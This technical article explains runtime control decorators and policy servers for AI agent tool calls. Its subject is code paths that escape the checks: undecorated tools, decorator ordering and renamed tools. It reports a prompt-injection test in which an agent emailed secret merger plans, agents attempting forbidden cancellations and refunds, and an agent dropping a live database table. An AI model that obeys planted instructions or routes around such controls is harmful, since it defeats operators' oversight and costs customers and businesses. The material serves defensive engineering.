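# Control decorators on AI agents and the code paths they leave unprotected

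## AI agents, tool calls and the idea of a runtime control

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions and other code carries them out. Companies use agents to query databases, send emails, run code and deal with customers, and any of these actions can do harm if the model chooses badly. One way to limit the harm is a control decorator, a Python wrapper that a developer puts around a function the agent can call. The wrapper applies a rule to each call before the function runs, or to the result afterwards. It acts only on calls that pass through it, so any other route the agent has to the same database or payment account is an unprotected path.

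Controls of this kind operate at runtime, while the agent is working, and do not change the model. The architecture in Tallam's (2026) *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* likewise constrains what an agent may do, but leaves it to other methods to limit what the model can be induced to say.

### The agent loop

A language model by itself only produces text. The code around it, called the harness, turns some of that text into actions. The harness gives the model a list of tools, which are functions with a name, a short description and the arguments each one takes. When the model's output contains a request to use a tool (a tool call), the harness reads the name and arguments, finds the matching function in its own code and runs it. It then adds the result to the text that the model receives next. The model responds with either another tool call,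 which the harness handles the same way, or a final answer.

Take an imaginary online shop whose support agent has three tools. `query_database` runs a query on the shop's database, `issue_refund` returns money to a customer through the shop's payment provider, and `send_email` sends a message. The shop has a rule that no refund may exceed $500. A customer complains that a lamp arrived broken. The model requests `query_database` with the order number, and the harness runs the query and returns a record with a price of $80. The model's next output is something like this:

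```json
{"tool": "issue_refund", "arguments": {"order_id": "A1042", "amount": 80}}
```

The harness runs the refund and reports that it went through, and the model finishes with a call to `send_email`. The model never contacts the payment provider. It outputs a line of text, which the harness treats as an instruction. Before the harness carries out that instruction, ordinary code holds the complete request and no money has moved.

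Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues (2026) call a request at that moment a candidate action. Their paper, *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, presents FORGE, a program that monitors agents and blocks calls that break a set of formal rules. They class messages, tool calls and tool results as events, and count an event as an action only if it affects the outside world or matters for security.

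### Why an instruction in the prompt is not a control

The easiest way to impose the $500 rule is to put it in the prompt, the text that the developer gives the model before the customer's first message. The prompt is only input to the model, so the rule may well make large refunds rarer but can't block them. If the model still outputs a call with an amount of 900, the harness finds `issue_refund`, runs it and pays out $900, because no code in the program checks the amount.

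Palumbo and colleagues measured how often agents attempt tool calls that their written rules forbid. They used τ²-Bench, a benchmark of simulated customer-service conversations with hundreds of lines of written rules on bookings, cancellations, refunds and payments. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. The written rules stayed in the prompt, and FORGE checked every tool call against a formal translation of the same rules. It blocked 93 calls in 68 of 600 airline trials and 153 calls in 131 of 1,368 retail trials, so roughly one conversation in ten contained at least one forbidden call. The largest group in the airline trials, 42 calls, were attempts to cancel reservations that did not qualify for cancellation. In the retail trials, 24 of the blocked calls would have sent a refund to a destination that the rules do not permit.

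These counts depend on how the policies were translated from English into formal language. If a rule became stricter in translation, the counts would include blocked calls that the shop or airline would not regard as violations. Palumbo and colleagues warn that a language model translating a policy can misstate a condition. Most of the forbidden calls came from agents that were still following the task. After a block, FORGE returned the reason to the agent, and 52 of the 68 airline trials and 108 of the 131 retail trials still ended in success.

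A smaller test of the same system covered prompt injection, the planting of instructions in material that an agent will read, which those customers were not attempting. The agent, running on GPT-4.1-mini, had to summarise a document and email the summary. The document contained a planted passage that claimed executive approval for sending secret merger plans to an outside address. The prompt forbade sending such data out, but the agent sent it in all five trials. With FORGE in place, it never succeeded. Five trials of one small model are weak evidence of how often the attack would work elsewhere, and a better model might well resist it. A more obedient agent would be worth having, but the shop's $500 limit would still hold only as long as the model's output happened to stay within it.

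### Policy, decision and enforcement

Engineers had terms for this problem long before language models. *A Framework for Policy-based Admission Control* (Yavatkar, Pendarakis and Guerin, 2000) discusses computer networks in which routers must decide who may reserve bandwidth. In this framework, a policy is based on rules that set the criteria for accessing and using a resource. The policy decision point is where a component applies the rules and reaches a decision, and the policy enforcement point is where that decision takes effect.

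When a message arrives, the enforcement point sends the decision point a request describing it. The decision point returns a verdict, and the enforcement point then admits or rejects the original message. Both can run on the same machine, or one remote server can decide for many enforcement points. In the shop, the policy is the $500 rule, the decision point is whatever code compares 900 with 500, and the enforcement point must act before the payment provider receives the order. Microsoft's *Agent Control Specification* divides the work for agents in the same way, with a runtime that returns verdicts and a host program that carries them out.

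The separation is useful because the two parts fail in different ways. A decision point can hold a correct rule and still have no effect on a refund that nobody submits to it. Yavatkar and colleagues guarded against one form of this by requiring the enforcement point to contact the decision point even when a request carries no policy information, so that a sender cannot escape the policy by leaving the information out. They also accepted that some machines in a network, which they called policy-ignorant nodes, would take no part in policy control, and suggested that nodes at the network's boundary could enforce policy for them. That arrangement protects a resource only against traffic that crosses the boundary.

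FORGE has separate paths for observing actions and stopping them. The observation path records messages, calls and results, and notes which of them may have influenced which. The enforcement path holds back a candidate action until a verdict arrives. The record doesn't block actions by itself, but it helps determine the verdict, since the same `send_email` call can be harmless or a leak depending on what the agent read a minute earlier.

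A record can be useful even when prevention fails. Saltzer and Schroeder call this idea compromise recording in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, a 1975 tutorial paper, and give the example of an unbreakable padlock on a flimsy filing cabinet. A thief will get at the papers, but the next person to open the cabinet will find it damaged. They add that computer systems rarely rely on this, because a clever attacker can undo the damage and erase the record of it. For the shop, the value of a log depends on the tool. If the log shows a $900 refund, staff can try to recover the money, but they can't use a log to retrieve an email that has reached the wrong customer.

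### What a Python decorator does

A decorator puts an enforcement point around a single function. Here is one for the shop's rule, followed by the function to which it applies:

```python
def control(func):
    def wrapper(order_id, amount):
        if amount > 500: raise PermissionError("refund above $500")
        result = func(order_id, amount)
        return result
    return wrapper

@control
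def issue_refund(order_id, amount):
    return payments.refund(order_id, amount)
```

The line `@control` is shorthand for passing the function `issue_refund`, as the developer wrote it, to `control` and then binding the name `issue_refund` to whatever `control` returns, which here is `wrapper`. The original function still exists, and `wrapper` refers to it as `func`.

Suppose the harness calls `issue_refund` with an amount of 900. The wrapper receives the arguments first, finds that the amount is over the limit, and raises an error, so the line that contacts the payment provider never runs. With an amount of 80, the wrapper calls the original function, stores its return value in `result`, and then returns it. A developer who wanted to inspect results would put the check between the call and the return. That check could change what the model receives, but it could not prevent the refund because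 the money would already have moved.

In this example the wrapper is both the decision point, because it makes the comparison, and the enforcement point, because it raises the error. If the developer replaces the comparison with a request to a policy server, only the enforcement stays in the wrapper. Either way, the decorator changes only what one name refers to. The function `payments.refund` is unchanged, and any other part of the shop's program that calls it directly bypasses the check. For the check to apply to the agent's calls, the harness's table of tools must contain the wrapper rather than the original function.

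FORGE uses a related technique from aspect-oriented programming, in which a tool inserts code at chosen points in an existing program. Some of this code records events, and some pauses a call, obtains a verdict, and lets the call proceed only if the verdict allows it. One of these points is where an agent framework dispatches its tool calls. A single insertion there can cover every tool the framework runs, whereas a developer using decorators has to remember to decorate each function.

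### The reference monitor and complete mediation

The standard for judging such a mechanism comes from a study for the United States Air Force, which wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer. Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, took as the main threat a malicious user, someone with legitimate access who can write programs and run them on the machine. No outer wall keeps such a person out. The defence therefore has to control what each program can refer to while it runs. Anderson's name for this idea is the reference monitor, which checks every reference by any program to any other program, data or device against a list of what the user in question may do. The hardware and software that put the idea into practice he called the reference validation mechanism, and he set three requirements for it:

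- It must be tamper-proof.
- It must run on every reference (in his words, it "must always be invoked").
- It must be small enough for people to analyse and test it, and to be sure that the analysis and tests are complete.

The mechanism must be tamper-proof, because if someone can alter it, its decisions can't be trusted. It must also be small enough to verify, because the security of the whole system depends on it. Unless people can establish that it works correctly in all cases and always runs, they have no basis for certifying the system as secure. Anderson argues that if a system suspends the check for some group of programs, those programs become part of the security apparatus and must themselves be tamper-proof and small enough to verify. In *Computer Security Technology Planning Study. Volume 2*, Anderson (1972) states explicitly that the check must apply to the operating system as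 well.

Anderson's example of failure was the HIS 635 computer with its operating system, GCOS III. The hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory. But the program had to call the operating system to read or write files, and most of the operating system ran with the confinement switched off. Even if the operating system itself counted as the validation mechanism, it contained between 200,000 and 300,000 instructions, far too many for anyone to verify, and several penetration exercises had succeeded against it.

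An agent has much the same structure. The model is tightly confined because it can produce only text, but the harness and the tool functions act on that text with whatever passwords and permissions the developer gave the program.

Saltzer and Schroeder turned the demand for constant checking into a general design principle, complete mediation: "Every access to every object must be checked for authority." They regarded it as the main foundation of a protection system and applied it to start-up, recovery, shutdown and maintenance as well as normal operation. They also required a foolproof way to identify the source of each request, and were suspicious of designs that save time by remembering the results of earlier checks. If the shop lowers its refund limit from $500 to $300, a component that reuses yesterday's approval of a $400 refund will still let the refund through.

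For agents, Tallam extends the principle from every access to every step of the agent's reasoning loop, with seven points of intervention between forming a plan and writing the audit record. More points give more chances to catch a bad plan early. For a rule like the shop's, the 1975 wording is still the more precise test because it starts from the object, which here is the shop's account with the payment provider. The developer has to ask whether every access to that account goes through the check, whichever piece of code makes it.

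### What a decorator can meet by itself

A decorator can itself be small enough to verify. Anyone who knows Python can read the wrapper above in a minute, and a handful of tests with amounts around 500 will cover its behaviour. But everything the wrapper relies on must be verified too, so a two-line wrapper that forwards each call to a large policy service is as hard to verify as the service. For FORGE, Palumbo and colleagues list as trusted the code that intercepts calls, the machinery that tracks which event influenced which, and the monitor that evaluates the policy.

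Python does not protect a wrapper from tampering by other code in the same process, which can rebind the name `issue_refund`. The support agent has no tool for running code or editing files, so its model has few ways to alter the wrapper. A programming agent with access to the files that contain its own controls may be able to edit them. Palumbo and colleagues exclude this case from their guarantee, which does not cover policies that let an agent take actions that could compromise the monitor, such as changing the policy or the state of the running process. The developer has to prevent such actions by other means, such as limiting the agent's tools, setting file permissions, or running the decision point in a separate process.

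Meeting the requirement to run on every access depends most of all on the rest of the program. The wrapper runs whenever code calls `issue_refund` by its decorated name, but it cannot make code use that name. Even FORGE, which inserts its checks much more widely, offers its guarantee only on the condition that it has inserted code at every channel through which a relevant action can reach the outside world. Its designers list channels it does not cover, such as network connections that agent code opens at a low level without the usual libraries. When they tested FORGE on AgentDojo, a benchmark of prompt-injection attacks, a few attacks still succeeded after they excluded those whose tool calls FORGE had fully blocked. In the configurations they analysed, the remaining attacks involved the agent's final written answer, which no check covered.

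Saltzer and Schroeder also recommended that a system refuse access by default and grant it only with permission. Decorators do the opposite, since a function without one runs freely. If the shop's developer adds another tool that pays out money and forgets the line `@control`, customers still get their refunds and no error appears. Saltzer and Schroeder explained that such mistakes go unnoticed because normal use seldom includes an attempt to take an improper path. They concluded that people have to find these errors by inspecting the mechanism line by line, which is practical only if the design is small and simple.

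## How a decorator checks a function call against a policy

The shop's wrapper has the $500 limit in its source code. Agent Control, an open-source project, keeps the decorator in the agent's program but moves the rule to a server. Galileo (2026), a company that sells monitoring tools and safety checks for agents, released the project on 11 March 2026 under the Apache 2.0 licence. Cisco then arranged to buy Galileo for Splunk, its monitoring business. According to Techzine's *Cisco strengthens AI observability by acquiring Galileo*, the companies expected to complete the sale around July 2026. Some of the newest documentation is on Splunk's site, and the instructions in Splunk's *Agent Control* require version 7.10.0 or later of the Python package.

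With Agent Control, the shop's refund function looks like this:

```python
agent_control.init(agent_name="shop-support")

@control()
async def issue_refund(order_id, amount):
    return await payments.refund(order_id, amount)
```

The `async` and `await` keywords let the program do other work while it waits for the payment provider or the policy server. The code no longer contains the $500 figure. In *Announcing Agent Control*, Galileo's co-founder Sheth says that developers place the decorators and a separate policy team decides what the decorators enforce.

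### Registering the agent and its controls

When the shop's program starts, `init` sends the agent's name and description to the Agent Control server and fetches the controls that apply to that name. According to Agent Control's reference for the Python package, the same call switches on the decorator. A developer can also use `init` to send the server a description of the agent's steps. A step is a single call to a language model or tool that a control can examine. By default, the package fetches the controls again every 60 seconds.

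Whoever manages the shop's policy also has to register the agent on the server, create a control and attach it to the agent, using a web page or a short script. The decorator contains no rule, so if nobody attaches a suitable control, `issue_refund` pays out any amount. A developer can write `@control(policy="strict-policy")`, but according to the reference, that label is only an aid to reading the code, so someone still has to attach a control.

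A server that stores the rule also needs protection, because anyone who can edit the controls can raise the refund limit without changing the agent's code. The quick-start setup in Agent Control's README starts the server without access keys, which the developers warn is dangerous in real use. A company can set separate groups of keys for its agents and administrators.

### What a control contains

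The shop's rule could take this form:

```json
{
  "enabled": true,
  "execution": "server",
  "scope": {"step_types": ["tool"], "stages": ["pre"]},
  "condition": {
    "selector": {"path": "input"},
    "evaluator": {
      "name": "refund-limit",
      "config": {"max_amount": 500}
    }
  },
  "action": {"decision": "deny"}
}
```

The scope determines when the check runs. This control applies to tool calls at the `pre` stage, before the tool runs, rather than at `post`, after it has run. The selector picks the data to inspect. Here that is the input, meaning the arguments the model supplied, but it could also be the output, a single field, the tool's name, or everything. The evaluator tests whether that data matches, and the action specifies what happens if it does.

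The scope above covers every tool, so the control also checks calls to `query_database` and `send_email`. Neither call has an amount in its arguments, so the evaluator has nothing to match and both calls continue.

`refund-limit` is an imaginary evaluator that the shop's developer would have to write. Agent Control comes with four evaluators, which work with regular expressions (patterns of characters), lists of values, JSON data and SQL (the language of database queries). Regular expressions are good for finding a card number in an email, because card numbers have a fixed shape, but poor for comparing quantities. A pattern for amounts above 500 would have to spell out which digits may appear in which position, and a developer could easily write one that matches 501 and 999 but misses 1,000 or 500.50. A company can also plug in other evaluators, including ones from other vendors and ones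 that use a language model to judge a text, such as Galileo's own Luna-2.

The format of a control changed during 2026. The launch post from Strands Agents, Amazon Web Services' agent framework, still shows the older layout, with the selector and evaluator directly beside the scope. The README now places them under `condition`, which lets an administrator combine several tests with "and", "or" and "not". For example, the shop could block a refund if the amount is above $500 and the product is not on a list of recalled goods. The web form described in Splunk's *Create a control* has fields for the same parts and for where the evaluator runs, either on the server or in the agent's process.

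### An $800 refund, checked before the payment

A customer asks for her money back on an $800 table, and the model agrees. The call then goes through these stages:

1. The model outputs a tool call for `issue_refund` with an amount of 800. The harness looks up the name and calls the wrapper.
2. The wrapper packs the arguments into a request, along with the agent's name, the type of step and the stage, `pre`.
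3. The server takes the controls attached to this agent and keeps those whose scope includes a tool call at the `pre` stage.
4. For the refund control, the selector extracts the arguments. The evaluator compares 800 with 500 and reports a match.
5. The server returns the decision to deny, and the wrapper raises an error named `ControlViolationError`.

The wrapper has not yet called the original function, so no money moves.

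The error contains a message and the name of the control that matched. The harness should catch the error and, as FORGE did, give the model the reason so it can tell the customer why the refund didn't go through. If no code catches the error, the $800 refund is still blocked, but the agent's run stops and the customer gets no answer.

An $80 refund follows the same route to the evaluator, which finds no match, so the wrapper calls the original function and the customer gets her money. If the shop has also attached a control for the `post` stage, the wrapper then sends a second request with the function's result.

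### What a check after the call can still prevent

Suppose the shop's administrator had written the refund control for the `post` stage and pointed the selector at the output, where the payment provider's receipt shows the amount. The provider would pay out $800 before the evaluator checked the amount, and the resulting `ControlViolationError` would withhold only the receipt.

The model receives an error and no receipt for the refund, much as it would if the payment had failed. It may well request the refund again, and unless the payment provider rejects duplicates, the customer gets $1,600. Microsoft's *Agent Control Specification Python SDK* covers a related case, in which a person must approve a result after the tool has run. Once the person approves it, the program is supposed to deliver the existing result without running the tool again.

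Checks that run after the function are useful when the harm lies in its result. The README shows this with a chat function that returns a made-up US social security number. A control at the `post` stage looks for groups of three, two and four digits separated by hyphens, and the wrapper raises an error before the calling code receives the text. The shop could check `query_database` the same way. If a customer record includes a card number, the check keeps the record from the model, which then can't put the number in an email. But this is safe only for queries that read, because a query that deletes a table will have done so before the check begins.

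Sheth says the error occurs before an unsafe action can proceed. For a tool call, this is true only of the `pre` stage. For a model call, a check after the response can also be early enough, because the harness has not yet run any tools the model requested.

The calling code must also wait for the verdict. Many chat programs display a model's answer word by word as it arrives, so a customer may have read half of it before a check on the complete answer finishes. In Microsoft's Python package, the adapter for LiteLLM (a proxy that forwards requests to models) holds back a streamed answer until the check has finished. The customer waits longer for the first word, but the program can still change or withhold the answer.

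### Deny and steer

Agent Control has five actions: deny, steer, warn, log and allow. Only deny and steer interfere with what the agent is doing. Deny refuses the step, while steer sends the model an explanation of what is wrong so that it can try again.

The Strands developers demonstrate both with an imaginary bank whose agent emails customers a monthly account summary. To write one, the agent has to read full account numbers, balances and social security numbers, but the bank doesn't want any unmasked identifier to appear in the email. A steer control checks the model's text for account numbers, social security numbers and large sums. Two deny controls check the arguments of the sending tool before it runs, one for credentials such as passwords and the other for internal system data.

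In the example, the agent looks up a customer called John and receives the account number 123456789012 and a balance of $45,234.56. The model drafts an email that contains both in full and mentions a deposit of $15,000. The steer control matches, and its guidance is to show only the last four digits of the account number and round the amounts to the nearest thousand dollars. The model's second draft shows the account number as ****9012 and the balance as approximately $45K. The model then calls the sending tool, neither deny control matches, and the email goes out.

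In the Strands integration, `AgentControlPlugin` raises the error for a deny, and `AgentControlSteeringHandler` turns a steer match into an instruction that the framework calls `Guide`. According to the Strands Agents reference documentation, when a `Guide` follows a model's response, the framework drops the response and calls the model again. When a `Guide` comes before a tool call, the framework cancels the call and gives the agent feedback. So a steer before a refund can stop the payment just as a deny does, provided the surrounding program carries out the cancellation, but what the agent receives afterwards is different.

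In this example, the steer control works only if the model writes out the email before calling the sending tool, as the bank's prompt tells it to, because the control examines that draft. If the model skipped the draft and put the email straight into the tool's arguments, only the deny controls would check it. The Strands developers say those controls look for credentials and internal data, but don't mention account numbers. To rule out unmasked account numbers, the bank would need another deny control on the sending tool. It could keep the steer control, which lets most emails reach the customer in an acceptable form. The developers give no figures on how often a model corrects its draft when told to.

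With the plain decorator, a steer match raises a different error, `ControlSteerError`, whose `steering_context` field holds the guidance. The developer must write code that catches this error, passes the guidance to the model and lets it try again. For the $800 refund, the guidance could be to forward the request to a member of staff. The Strands developers recommend deny for content that must never proceed, such as credentials in a tool's arguments. Deny also seems right for the refund limit if the shop allows no exceptions.

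### Attaching the check to a framework

Instead of decorating each tool, a developer can attach the same check to the framework that runs them all. With Strands, the developer passes `AgentControlPlugin` to the framework once, when creating the agent:

```python
agent = Agent(
    tools=[query_database, issue_refund, send_email],
    plugins=[AgentControlPlugin(agent_name="shop-support")],
)
```

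Strands sends notifications, called events, to subscribed plugins at each stage of an agent's run. By default, the Agent Control plugin responds to seven events, which are listed in Strands Agents' *Agent Control*. One occurs at the start of a run. The other six occur before and after each model call, tool call, and node (a stage in a workflow that links several agents).

When the model requests `issue_refund`, the framework emits an event before running the tool. The plugin reads the tool's name and arguments from the event and has them evaluated against the controls on the server. If the call is denied, the plugin raises `ControlViolationError`, and the framework never starts the tool. The function needs no decorator, and a control can still apply to a single tool because the event includes the tool's name.

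If the shop's developer adds a second tool that pays out money, its calls produce the same events as the other tools' calls, so the plugin checks them too. The existing refund control would catch an $800 payment made through the new tool, as long as the evaluator recognises the name of the tool's argument. The developer therefore does not have to remember to add a decorator to each tool that Strands runs. However, the plugin receives no event when other code in the program calls `issue_refund` directly. A decorator on the function would check that call, so a developer may have reason to use both the plugin and the decorator.

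A developer can also give the plugin a shorter list of events. The Strands documentation does this to combine the two components from the bank example, so that the plugin checks only tool calls and the steering handler deals with the model's text. A shorter list avoids checking the same text twice, but any event the developer omits goes unchecked unless another component handles it. The plugin must also use the same agent name as `init`.

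### Microsoft's Agent Control Specification

Microsoft's Agent Control Specification is a separate project with a similar name. It has a format for describing policies and a runtime that returns verdicts to the host, which in the shop would be the harness. The host calls the runtime at eight intervention points: at the start and end of a session, once the user's input is ready, before and after each model call, before and after each tool call, and before the final answer is sent.

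At each point, the host sends the runtime a snapshot, a complete description of the current situation. Microsoft's announcement gives the example of an agent that must not email anyone outside the company. A file called the manifest links the point before a tool call to a rule written in Rego, a policy language. When the model requests `send_email`, the host puts the tool's name and arguments in the snapshot. The runtime converts them to a standard form and passes them to the rule, which detects an outside address. The runtime returns the verdict "deny", and the host must then block the email. Microsoft shows a Python program and a Node.js program that load the same manifest and get the same verdict. To limit refunds, the shop would use the same setup but have the rule compare the refund amount with a limit instead of checking the address.

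The runtime has five verdicts:

| Verdict | What the host does | Possible use in the shop |
|---|---|---|
| Allow | Goes ahead | An $80 refund |
| Warn | Goes ahead and records or displays a warning | A $480 refund, close to the limit |
| Deny | Blocks the action | An $800 refund |
| Escalate | Asks an approver, and blocks the action if there is none | An $800 refund that a manager may approve |
| Transform | Uses altered data in place of the original | A reply with the card number removed |

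If an email contains a card number, a transform verdict supplies a version without it, and the model doesn't have to do anything. A steer verdict instead gives the model guidance for writing a new version, which may read better but depends on the model following that guidance. Microsoft's announcement listed four verdicts and treated redaction as a separate effect, but the current toolkit has a fifth, transform. The specification is still in public preview, and Microsoft warns that its details may change again.

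None of Agent Control's five actions corresponds directly to escalation, although Galileo lists human approval of sensitive transactions among the product's uses. A team using Agent Control would have to build the approval step around a deny or a steer. In Microsoft's Python package, the developer supplies a function that contacts the approver for an escalation but not for a plain deny. If the approver agrees, the original call goes ahead. If the answer will take a while, the function can suspend the call and return a reference that the host can use to resume it later.

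The runtime keeps no state between checks, so the host has to include in the snapshot any history that a policy uses, such as whether the agent has read a confidential document. To limit a customer's total refunds for the month, for example, the shop's harness would have to add the earlier refunds to the snapshot.

Microsoft also describes the runtime as deterministic, meaning that the same manifest, snapshot and supporting evidence always produce the same verdict. That evidence may include another language model's assessment of a text, which can vary even when the text is the same. Checking a refund limit takes only arithmetic, so the guarantee holds in full there.

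Much like a decorator, the `protect_tool` function in the Python package wraps a tool and runs one check before the tool runs and another after. There are also ready-made wrappers, called adapters, for several agent frameworks. Many frameworks offer more than one way to run the same object, and an adapter usually guards only one of them. The adapter for LangChain, for example, guards the method `ainvoke` on a tool or a chain of steps. On a chain, it also blocks `invoke`, `batch` and `stream`, so a developer who uses one of them gets an error. This follows Saltzer and Schroeder's advice to refuse by default, but code that still holds the original object can bypass the adapter and run the object without a check.

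### The time a check takes

A check on a server delays the call until the answer comes back. The figures published with Agent Control's README come from the project's own tests on a laptop with an Apple M5 chip and 16 GB of memory. The server ran on the same machine, and each test lasted two minutes. For the response times, five simulated users sent requests at once, and each request had 500 characters of content to evaluate.

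| Controls | Median time | 99% of requests finished within | Requests per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 36 ms | 61 ms | 437 |
| 10 | 35 ms | 66 ms | 349 |
| 50 | 63 ms | 91 ms | 199 |

Going from one control to fifty added only 27 ms to the median time, or about half a millisecond per control. Most of the time for a single control therefore seems to be spent handling the request, so shortening the list of controls saves little time compared with making fewer separate requests.

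Sheth gives the example of an agent that runs six functions in a row, each with its own control point. If every function is checked before and after it runs, the agent makes 12 requests. At 36 ms each, they add about 0.43 seconds to the task. With fifty controls, the total would be about 0.76 seconds. The README also lists 40 to 46 ms for the built-in evaluators with one control, but doesn't explain why this is higher than the 36 ms in its main results. At that speed, the 12 requests would add around half a second.

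A half-second delay is probably acceptable for a support agent, since the model often needs several seconds to compose a reply. The delay would matter more for an agent that makes hundreds of quick tool calls. Its developer could attach controls only at the stages that need them, which for the refund tool means before the call, or run the evaluators in the agent's own process. The published results don't include timings for running evaluators this way.

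Medians also don't show the slowest requests. About one request in a hundred took longer than 61 ms with a single control. If slow responses occur independently, a task with 12 requests has about an 11% chance of including at least one.

The project's developers describe the figures as a rough guide for other developers and advise against using them to plan a production system. The agent and the server ran on one laptop, so the timings leave out the delay a real network would add to every check. The evaluator timings cover only the four built-in evaluators. An evaluator that sends the text to a language model could take far longer than 36 ms, and a longer text could slow down any evaluator. Every request also finished without an error, so the tests don't show how long an agent would wait for a server that is overloaded or has stopped responding.

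## Functions inside the agent's program that no check covers

A gap inside an agent's program is a function with a real effect that the agent can reach without passing through a decorator's wrapper. A function has a real effect if it changes something outside the conversation, such as a database record or a bank balance, or sends information to someone. A function that only formats a date needs no decorator. A developer can find these gaps by reading the program's source code, but not the gaps left by shell commands and direct network connections, which take effect outside the program's functions.

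A function is also left unchecked if its wrapper runs but no rule on the server applies to the call.

### Functions without a decorator

In both Agent Control and Splunk, developers have to add a decorator themselves to each tool and each function that calls a model, and forgetting one causes no error.

A developer is unlikely to forget the decorator on a function called `issue_refund`. The risk is greater with functions that don't look dangerous. Suppose the shop keeps each customer's store credit in its table of customers, and the agent has two tools that write to that table:

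```python
@control()
async def add_store_credit(customer_id, amount):
    await db.increase("customers", customer_id, "credit", amount)

async def update_customer(customer_id, changes):
    await db.update("customers", customer_id, changes)
```

The developer decorated the first function because it gives away money, and the shop's administrator set a limit of $500 on `amount`. The second function was meant only for correcting addresses and phone numbers, but `changes` can name any column in the table. When a customer complains that her credit balance is wrong, the model may well call `update_customer` with `{"credit": 900}`, which no check covers. This can happen without anyone tricking the model, because either function could do the job.

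Decorating `update_customer` would not be enough, because the existing control reads an argument called `amount`, which this function doesn't have. The administrator would also need a control that reads `credit` inside `changes`. Alternatively, the developer could restrict the function to the address and phone columns so that it can't change `credit` at all.

A decorated function can also have an effect that its arguments don't reveal. Suppose the shop adds a tool called `close_complaint`, which takes an order number and a resolution. If the resolution is "full refund", the function looks up the price and calls `payments.refund` directly. The wrapper around `close_complaint` sends the server only the order number and the resolution, so the server has no amount to check against the $500 limit. If the function called the decorated `issue_refund` instead, that call would pass through the `issue_refund`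 wrapper with the amount included.

### Registering a tool before wrapping it

A function can have a decorator and still be unprotected if the harness stored a reference to the original first. Many programs use one decorator to add a function to the table of tools and another to protect it:

```python
TOOLS = {}

def register(func):
    TOOLS[func.__name__] = func
    return func

@control()
@register
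async def issue_refund(order_id, amount):
    return await payments.refund(order_id, amount)
```

Python applies decorators from the bottom up. Here `register` runs first and puts the original function in `TOOLS`. Then `control` builds the wrapper, and Python binds the name `issue_refund` to it. When the model requests a refund, the harness runs the original function from `TOOLS` without a check. Swapping the two decorator lines fixes this, because `register` then receives the wrapper.

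An ordinary test can miss this mistake. If the developer's test calls `issue_refund` by name with an amount of 900, Python runs the wrapper, the server denies the call and the test passes. The agent's calls, however, bypass the wrapper. To expose the gap, the test has to send a tool call through the harness, as the model would.

In some frameworks, the order of the lines doesn't matter because the harness looks up the function by name at each call and finds the wrapper. But a similar problem can arise when a developer wraps a function after the program has started. Any file that has already imported the function by name keeps its own reference to the original, so calls from that file go unchecked.

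### A control that does not match the call

Even when the harness calls the wrapper, the server may have no control that applies. Suppose the administrator applies the refund control only to a tool named `issue_refund`, and a developer later renames the function `refund_order`. The wrapper sends the new name, the server finds no control for it, and an $800 refund goes through. The agent's program can't distinguish this from a permitted $80 refund, because no control matched in either case. Developers own the function names and a separate policy team owns the rules, so both groups may miss the mismatch.

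A control can also miss a step because of its type. The shop's refund control applies only to steps of type `tool`, so it would not cover a request of type `llm_inference`, like the example in Agent Control's Python package reference. Similarly, if the control's selector points to `amount` but a new version of the function names that argument `value`, the evaluator has nothing to compare with 500.

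A mistake in connecting the agent to its controls can disable all of them. In Splunk's product, an administrator attaches a control to an Agent Stream within a project. The developer has to give Agent Control the stream's ID rather than its readable name, because the package uses the ID to fetch the controls. If the developer supplies the name instead, the agent may have every decorator in place but no controls to apply. Someone can also switch a control off in the web form, perhaps for a test, and forget to switch it back on.

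Other products also depend on matching names. IBM's example content control for its Orchestrate agent platform runs before and after a call to an agent named `my-agent`, and its file has optional fields for tool and model names. A team that renames the agent presumably has to update the file too. A control that runs only before and after the agent call does not examine each tool call in between.

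### Would a decorator have saved the dropped table?

Sheth opens his announcement of Agent Control with an incident at an unnamed Fortune 500 company. He says an agent deleted a table from a live database the month before the launch. The team had written an if-statement that searched for "DROP TABLE", the SQL command for deleting a table, in the SQL from one tool, but the agent used a different tool. An alert went out at 3 a.m. on a Saturday, and the engineers had to shut the agents down. Sheth gives no source, and Galileo has a product to promote, so the story can illustrate a gap but is not evidence of how often such gaps do damage.

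Sheth blames hardcoded checks scattered through the code of many agents. To see whether his decorator would have helped, suppose the team had put `@control()` on `query_database`, as he does in his own example, and had moved the search for "DROP TABLE" to the server. The story doesn't describe the second tool, but it could have looked like this:

```python
@control()
async def query_database(sql):
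    return await db.execute(sql)

async def manage_table(table, operation):
    return await db.execute(f"{operation} TABLE {table}")
```

The agent calls `manage_table` with the arguments `orders` and `DROP`. No wrapper intercepts the call, so the table is deleted, as it was in the story. Moving the rule from an if-statement to a server doesn't prevent this, because the call reaches neither of them.

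Suppose the developer had also decorated `manage_table`. The wrapper would send the server two separate arguments, `orders` and `DROP`. The evaluator would search them for "DROP TABLE" and find no match, because the function puts the phrase together only after the check, and the table would again be deleted. Agent Control's built-in SQL evaluator would not help either, since the arguments contain no complete query for it to analyse.

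Preventing the deletion requires both a decorator on the second tool and a control on the server that blocks the `DROP` operation before the call. A team would have had to think of the second tool in advance, and could then have blocked the deletion with a second if-statement.

A check attached to the framework, such as the Strands Agents plugin, would have met the first condition without a decorator on the second tool, but someone would still have had to write a matching control. A central rule has an advantage over the if-statement because its scope can include every tool call the agent makes. If the second tool had accepted a complete SQL command, a rule that searched all calls for "DROP TABLE" could have caught the command even though the rule's author had never heard of that tool.

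### Sub-agents and the limits of OpenAI's guardrails

Some programs divide the work among several agents. The shop's support agent might pass billing questions to a second agent with its own prompt and tools. A decorator on the support agent's refund function doesn't cover a separate refund function that the billing agent uses. Checking the request between agents is a poor substitute, because the request may contain only "sort out order A1042". The $900 amount doesn't appear until the billing agent's model chooses a tool.

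OpenAI's Agents SDK is a library for building AI agents in Python or JavaScript. It has three kinds of check, which OpenAI calls guardrails. Input guardrails check the user's message, output guardrails check the final answer, and tool guardrails check tool calls. According to OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review*, input guardrails run only for the first agent in a chain, and output guardrails run only for the agent that produces the final answer.

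A support agent might pass a complaint to a billing agent, which pays a refund and passes the conversation to a third agent that writes the reply. The support agent's input guardrails check the customer's message, and the third agent's output guardrails check the reply. Any input or output guardrails on the billing agent don't run, because it is in the middle of the chain.

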